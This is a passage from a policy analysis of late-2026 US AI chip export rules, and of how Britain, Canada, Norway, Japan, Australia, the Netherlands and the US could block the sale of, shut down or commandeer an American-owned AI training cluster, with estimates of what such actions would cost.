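Under the rule, a company that wanted a general authorization to build outside the top tier had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and the listed allies, according to Mondaq. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States (Collins and Bronk, 2025, *AI Geoeconomics*).

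For an American company with 1,000 megawatts of chips, that meant at least 500 megawatts in the United States and at most 250 outside the top tier. If the company built nothing outside the top tier, these two limits would have let it put 500 megawatts in allied countries, even all of it in Norway. Having the other half at home would have limited the damage if Norway later closed the site, but the rule didn't otherwise protect a company against depending on one ally.

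On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

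The old rule remained in the regulations in the meantime, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned companies in February that a later administration could enforce it. That risk ended on 19 November 2026, when the bureau formally repealed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights.

### The export rules in December 2026

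An American company can now generally send advanced chips to its own data center in any of the six countries without a license. Destination-based license requirements currently cover China, other countries of concern and, since 19 November, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but American-owned companies in those last five are excepted. The rules no longer appear to require an American company to keep a particular share of its computing at home.

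In an allied country, who uses the chips matters more. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that a buyer headquartered in China needs a license wherever it is located. The November rule extends this requirement to remote access. Supplying chips to a data center anywhere in the world now requires a license if the supplier knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

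Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. They would need about a megawatt of power, or about 1% of the capacity of a 100-megawatt site. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between Britain and Norway.

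The rule also covers later changes in use. If an American company builds a cluster in Japan for its own models and then rents part of it to a Chinese company, it may need a license even though the chips do not move. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

This was a sharp change. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The official aim, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

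The rule took effect three days after the government released the text for public inspection. The lenient treatment of allies could change just as quickly because it depends on regulations, not treaties. Most advanced chips also remain subject to American export law after they arrive in an allied country, including many made abroad with American technology.

This gives Washington some leverage over a host state that takes a cluster from its owner. Washington could require a license for any transfer of the chips to the host government and forbid American companies to repair them or supply parts. Enforcing the license requirement against the host government would be nearly impossible, but Nvidia would probably obey the ban on repairs and parts. The host might be able to run the chips it had, but would struggle to replace them as they failed.

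### The arguments about where to build

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* for building the largest AI clusters in the United States or close democratic allies. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years. The main alternative location at the time was the Gulf, and Aschenbrenner warned that a dictatorship with physical access to a cluster could steal the model weights, seize the chips at a critical moment, or threaten to seize them to get its way.

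Aschenbrenner considered what a host state could do, but treated seizure as a danger from dictatorships. It is reasonable to rank dictatorships as the greater danger, since an American company can sue the Dutch government in independent courts and has much less protection in an autocracy. But that doesn't show that democracies are safe enough, given the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia and the British government's at British Steel.

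American senators, too, have mostly argued about the Gulf and China. When President Trump announced deals for very large data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, Democratic senators including Chuck Schumer objected that the chips could end up helping China. Some critics also thought the United States should build these clusters at home. Later that year the Senate backed a proposal by the Republican Jim Banks to make chipmakers serve American buyers before customers in China and other countries under arms embargoes, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill. The proposal would not have limited sales to Britain or Norway.

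Collins and Bronk, writing for Rice University's Baker Institute, argue instead that American companies should also use electricity in other countries, because China can add power plants and transmission lines much faster than the United States can. They want Washington and its allies to finance data centers and power plants together, so that as much of the world's AI as possible runs on American and allied equipment. They think the United States made a serious mistake by letting the Chinese company Huawei build so many of the world's 5G phone networks.

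Collins and Bronk worry mainly about a hostile supplier, and their argument largely depends on allies being reliable hosts. They use a case from 1941, when the United States helped Bolivia nationalize an airline that Germans had founded, to show how Washington can push a rival out of important infrastructure. Bolivia bought out the German shareholders at a fair price and an American airline took over the routes, all in about nine months. But Bolivia, as the host state, had the power to remove the foreign owner, and a host state could use the same power against an American one.

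Of these arguments, only the one from Brookings treats the legal powers of close allies as a risk in its own right. Its August 2026 paper, part of a project funded by Google's charitable arm, also compares dependence on overseas clusters with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. If a large share of training moved to a few countries, the United States might have to promise to defend them, and moving the clusters back would take years.

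Brookings asks which kinds of work can go to which countries and under what conditions, and notes that the answer may depend on whether an American or a foreign company runs the site. It doesn't conclude that companies should stay in the United States. It plans to compare host countries' laws in papers due by about May 2027. So far it has identified the danger from allied governments but hasn't estimated how large it is in any one country.

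## One American-owned cluster under each country's law

A hypothetical example makes these laws easier to compare. Through a local subsidiary, an American cloud company owns a 200-megawatt data center with 100,000 AI chips. An American AI company rents all the chips for a training run. The subsidiary's technicians look after the electricity and cooling, but engineers in Seattle administer the servers, and only the AI company holds the keys to the model weights.

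Consider three events at this site:

- **Sale:** The cloud company sells the subsidiary to a South Korean investment fund.
- **Shutdown:** Hackers take over some of the servers and use them to attack the host's electricity grid. The government wants the whole site off for 30 days.
- **Use of the chips:** A foreign state launches a serious cyber attack on hospitals and power companies. The government wants the chips for 30 days to run AI models that find and fix weaknesses in their software.

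The table gives the law each government would most likely use. Many entries are estimates, because governments have rarely or never used these powers on an AI cluster. A dagger (†) marks powers that were not in force in December 2026.

| Event | Host | Law | Who decides, and how fast | Payment to the owner | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Britain | National Security and Investment Act; planned rules† may make notice compulsory | Cabinet Office minister, up to 105 working days | No right to it | Lawfulness |
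| Sale | Canada | Investment Canada Act | Industry minister, then cabinet, up to 200 days | None | Lawfulness |
| Sale | Norway | Security Act | Cabinet, within weeks | No right to it | Lawfulness |
| Sale | Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Finance minister and sector minister, 30 days to four months | None | Owner can ask a court to cancel an order |
| Sale | Australia | Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act | Treasurer, weeks or months | Probably none | Lawfulness |
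| Sale | Netherlands | Telecommunications Sector (Undesirable Control) Act | Minister, six months in the Kyndryl case | Probably none | Objection, then court |
| Sale | United States | Foreign investment review | Committee, then president, about three or four months | None | Very limited |
| Shutdown | Britain | Civil Contingencies Act; later, perhaps a direction under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill† | Ministers, within hours; Parliament votes afterwards | Uncertain | Courts can quash the regulations |
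| Shutdown | Canada | Emergencies Act | Cabinet, immediately; Parliament votes afterwards | Reasonable compensation | Lawfulness |
| Shutdown | Norway | Security Act, section 2-5 | Cabinet, within days | No right to it | Lawfulness |
| Shutdown | Japan | 2025 cyber defense law, for the hacked machines only | Police, normally after a commission approves | Unclear | Untested |
| Shutdown | Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Home affairs minister, about a day | Probably none | Lawfulness, in the High Court |
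| Shutdown | Netherlands | No close fit in the screening or supply laws | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shutdown | United States | No general power in peacetime; a warrant might cover the hacked machines | Judge, within days | Probably none | Owner can challenge the warrant |
| Use of the chips | Britain | Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, within hours; Parliament votes afterwards | Likely, to satisfy human rights law | Courts can quash the regulations |
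| Use of the chips | Canada | Emergencies Act | Cabinet, immediately; Parliament votes afterwards | Reasonable compensation | Lawfulness |
| Use of the chips | Norway | Emergency preparedness act of 1950 | Cabinet, within days | Full compensation for property taken | Lawfulness |
| Use of the chips | Japan | Self-Defense Forces Act, but only in an armed attack | Governors, after the prime minister orders a defense operation | Losses that normally result | Untested |
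| Use of the chips | Australia | Probably a contract; an order under the critical infrastructure law is untested | Home affairs minister, about a day for an order | Reasonable, if the state acquires property | Lawfulness, in the High Court |
| Use of the chips | Netherlands | Goods Availability Act, mainly to keep the chips in place | Any minister, within days | Compensation for losses | Objection, then court |
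| Use of the chips | United States | Defense Production Act | President or a federal agency, days or weeks | Usually the normal price | Federal courts |

### A blocked sale wouldn't stop the training run

If the host state refused the sale, the American cloud company would keep the site, the rental contract would continue and the chips would keep running. The company would have to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price, as Rolls-Royce did with Bergen Engines. A review could last longer than the training run without interrupting it.

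A conditional approval might be worse for the AI company. If the government required the new owner to reserve a tenth of the computing power for local users, someone would have to give up 10,000 chips. The rental contract would determine whether the AI company had to accept the loss or could demand a refund.

Ge Wenting, a lawyer who advises on foreign investment, told Yicai that Chinese companies that want to buy into European data centers should take a passive stake, keep sensitive customers and data out of the deal, let a local team run the site, and talk to regulators early. The South Korean fund could follow most of this advice.

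### The reason for a shutdown matters more than its length

If hackers were attacking the grid from inside the cluster, Britain, Norway and Australia could probably order the site switched off within days. Canada could too, if its cabinet showed that the attack was a national emergency. In Australia, the minister would need two authorizations because each lasts at most 20 days.

The full 30 days would be harder to defend. If engineers removed the hackers in three days, the British, Norwegian and Australian governments would struggle to show that the remaining 27 days were necessary. Japanese police would lose their power over the machines as soon as the threat ended.

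If the danger came from the model being trained and nobody had hacked anything, Norway's law would fit best. British ministers could act only if the situation were urgent, and the other five governments would have either a weak legal argument or no suitable law.

A government might also order only a partial stop, letting the AI company answer users' requests but not train models. To check compliance, officials would need more than electricity readings, which can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model.

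A 5 percent error rate would still give officials about 36 wrong answers if they took a reading every hour for 30 days. Researchers also haven't systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. A suspicious government might find it simpler to order the whole cluster shut down.

### What 30 idle days would cost

Idling 100,000 chips for 30 days (720 hours) loses 72 million chip-hours, worth $216 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collects the prices that cloud companies advertise, and its November 2026 medians for Nvidia chips give higher totals.

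| Chip and type of rental | Price per chip-hour | 30 days, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $3.00 | $216 million |
| H100, reserved in advance | $3.26 | $235 million |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | $282 million |
| B300, reserved in advance | $5.02 | $361 million |
| B200, on demand | $7.99 | $575 million |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | $671 million |

The reserved B300 is the closest match. The site has 2 kilowatts of power per chip, including cooling, which fits Nvidia's newer chips better than the H100. A company that rents a whole cluster for a training run would also book it in advance. So the best replacement for the $216 million is $361 million, or about $12 million a day.

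The figure may still be too high, because the index leaves out privately negotiated contracts and a customer that takes 100,000 chips can probably get a discount. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus of servers.

The $361 million is rent, and which company loses it depends on the contract. The cloud company loses the income if a government order excuses the AI company from paying; otherwise, the AI company pays for chips it can't use. Idling the site would save only about $11.5 million in electricity, at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour.

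The AI company also loses a month, and it may not be able to make up the time by paying for other chips. In early November, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 10 percent of B300 listings and 15 percent of B200 listings. Those are percentages of advertisements, not chips, so it is hard to infer the total supply from them. But even a large surplus might be scattered among many data centers, and this training run needs 100,000 chips linked together.

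Of the seven governments, only Canada's would clearly owe compensation for the shutdown itself. A treaty claim could take years. Disobeying could be much cheaper than obeying. In Australia, for example, the maximum company fine for refusing an order to act is less than half an hour's rent for the cluster.

### Cutting the power is easy, but using the chips is hard

Officials can cut the power without help from either American company. They can tell the grid company to disconnect the site, then switch off the backup generators or wait for the fuel to run out. This wouldn't necessarily ruin the training run, because AI companies regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's state from which training can resume. If the last checkpoint was an hour old, a sudden power cut would destroy 100,000 chip-hours of work, worth about $500,000, which is very little compared with the cost of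 the month that follows.

Officials would need staff, credentials and software to run the chips. The local technicians may not have the administrator passwords and cryptographic keys that control the servers. The cloud company's software may also need permission from a computer in the United States every time a server starts, and the engineers in Seattle could withdraw it in minutes.

#### The model weights

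The host state would have even more trouble reading the weights. They are encrypted on the disks, but during training the chips normally hold them in readable form in memory, although some newer chips can protect that memory from the rest of the machine. Cutting the power clears the memory and leaves only the encrypted copies. Unless someone hands over the keys, the government would therefore probably have to get into the cluster while it is still running and before the owner notices.

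Even a readable copy might be of limited use for continuing the training run, because the host would also need the AI company's training code, its data and people who understand both. Running the half-trained model would be easier, but the model may not be much better than one anybody can download.

#### Starting again with different software

The host could instead erase the servers and install its own software. This might be enough for the emergency in the example, because finding flaws in a hospital's software doesn't require 100,000 linked chips. Engineers could run copies of a freely available model on small groups of chips, setting up one group at a time.

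A month would give the host little time to learn how to run the cluster. If it took 21 days to get a fifth of the chips working, those 20,000 chips would provide 4.3 million chip-hours in the remaining nine days, or 6 percent of what the cluster could have done in the whole month. At the reserved B300 price, the host would get about $22 million worth of computing and might owe the owner $361 million. The 21 days are only a guess, and a country with excellent engineers and some of the passwords might do much better.

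Ministers would probably do better to call the company and offer to pay for its help than to send in the police, unless the US government had forbidden it to help. A large cloud company may have several other data centers and thousands of customers in the host country, so it has a lot to lose by locking the servers. It might also want to help hospitals that are under attack.

The US government is in a much stronger position with a cluster in Texas. It can get working chips by sending a priority order to the company whose engineers already have the passwords. The AI company would still lose its 30 days. If the danger is a government takeover of the computing power, American law protects this training run less than Japanese law does outside an armed attack.

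#### Locks built into the chips

Future chips might make seizure even less useful. In one design Ansari describes, each chip contains up to 10,000 small security blocks, which would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Every block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and when it runs out the chip needs a new license to continue. If an authority in the United States issued the licenses, the chips could stop working even if the host state controlled the building, the staff and the passwords.

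Data centers do not work this way yet. Ansari says the idea needs research and cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the locks and another four years to get the chips into wide use. Even if chipmakers had started in April 2026, when the paper came out, the locks wouldn't be common before late 2031. For now, the owner's control depends on passwords and software, which are easier to get around than a lock inside the chip.

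### An ordinary permit can also stop a site

On 26 November 2026, inspectors from the Belgian region of Wallonia ordered about 300 construction workers to stop work at a Google data center in Farciennes, near Charleroi, according to Lutz's *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week* (2026). The authorities gave the company a verbal notice, according to Telecompaper's *Google ordered to halt data centre construction in Wallonia*. The inspectors didn't use an emergency power or an investment law.

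The dispute is about water. Google had a permit from 2024 for three air-cooled data centers, but then asked to merge two of them into one larger building cooled with water from the River Sambre. It got permission in April 2026. *Google halts Belgian data centre in permit dispute* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the regional planning minister, François Desquesnes, refused the new permit in August after a citizen appealed. Desquesnes thought the river might not always have enough water because of climate change. Google challenged the refusal and kept building. By the time inspectors arrived, a 30,000-square-meter building was almost finished.

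Google says its original permit is still valid, and that since August it has mainly maintained the site, kept it safe and done work the permit allows (The Brussels Times, *Google insists Belgian data centre works had been approved*, 2026). Belgium's Council of State, a court that reviews government decisions, plans to hear Google's appeal on 7 January, 42 days after the halt. If the invented cluster stood idle for that long, the lost rent would be about $506 million.

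Google's building wasn't running yet, so nobody lost a training run. A finished data center is harder to stop this way because the owner normally has its building permits by then. But the owner may still need permission to take water from a river or run generators, and a court can sometimes cancel a permit after a site has opened.

American sites have the same problem. Three days before the Belgian inspection, a Virginia judge stopped construction at another Google campus because county supervisors had broken the state's open-government law. They had added an agreement with Google to the agenda mid-meeting and approved it 5–0 without discussion. The judge ordered a new public hearing, according to Lutz.

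The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could soon speed up data center permits by requiring each member country, including the Netherlands, to set up zones where permit decisions take no more than 12 months. Faster decisions might not have helped Google in Farciennes, where it got its new permit in April and lost it four months later.
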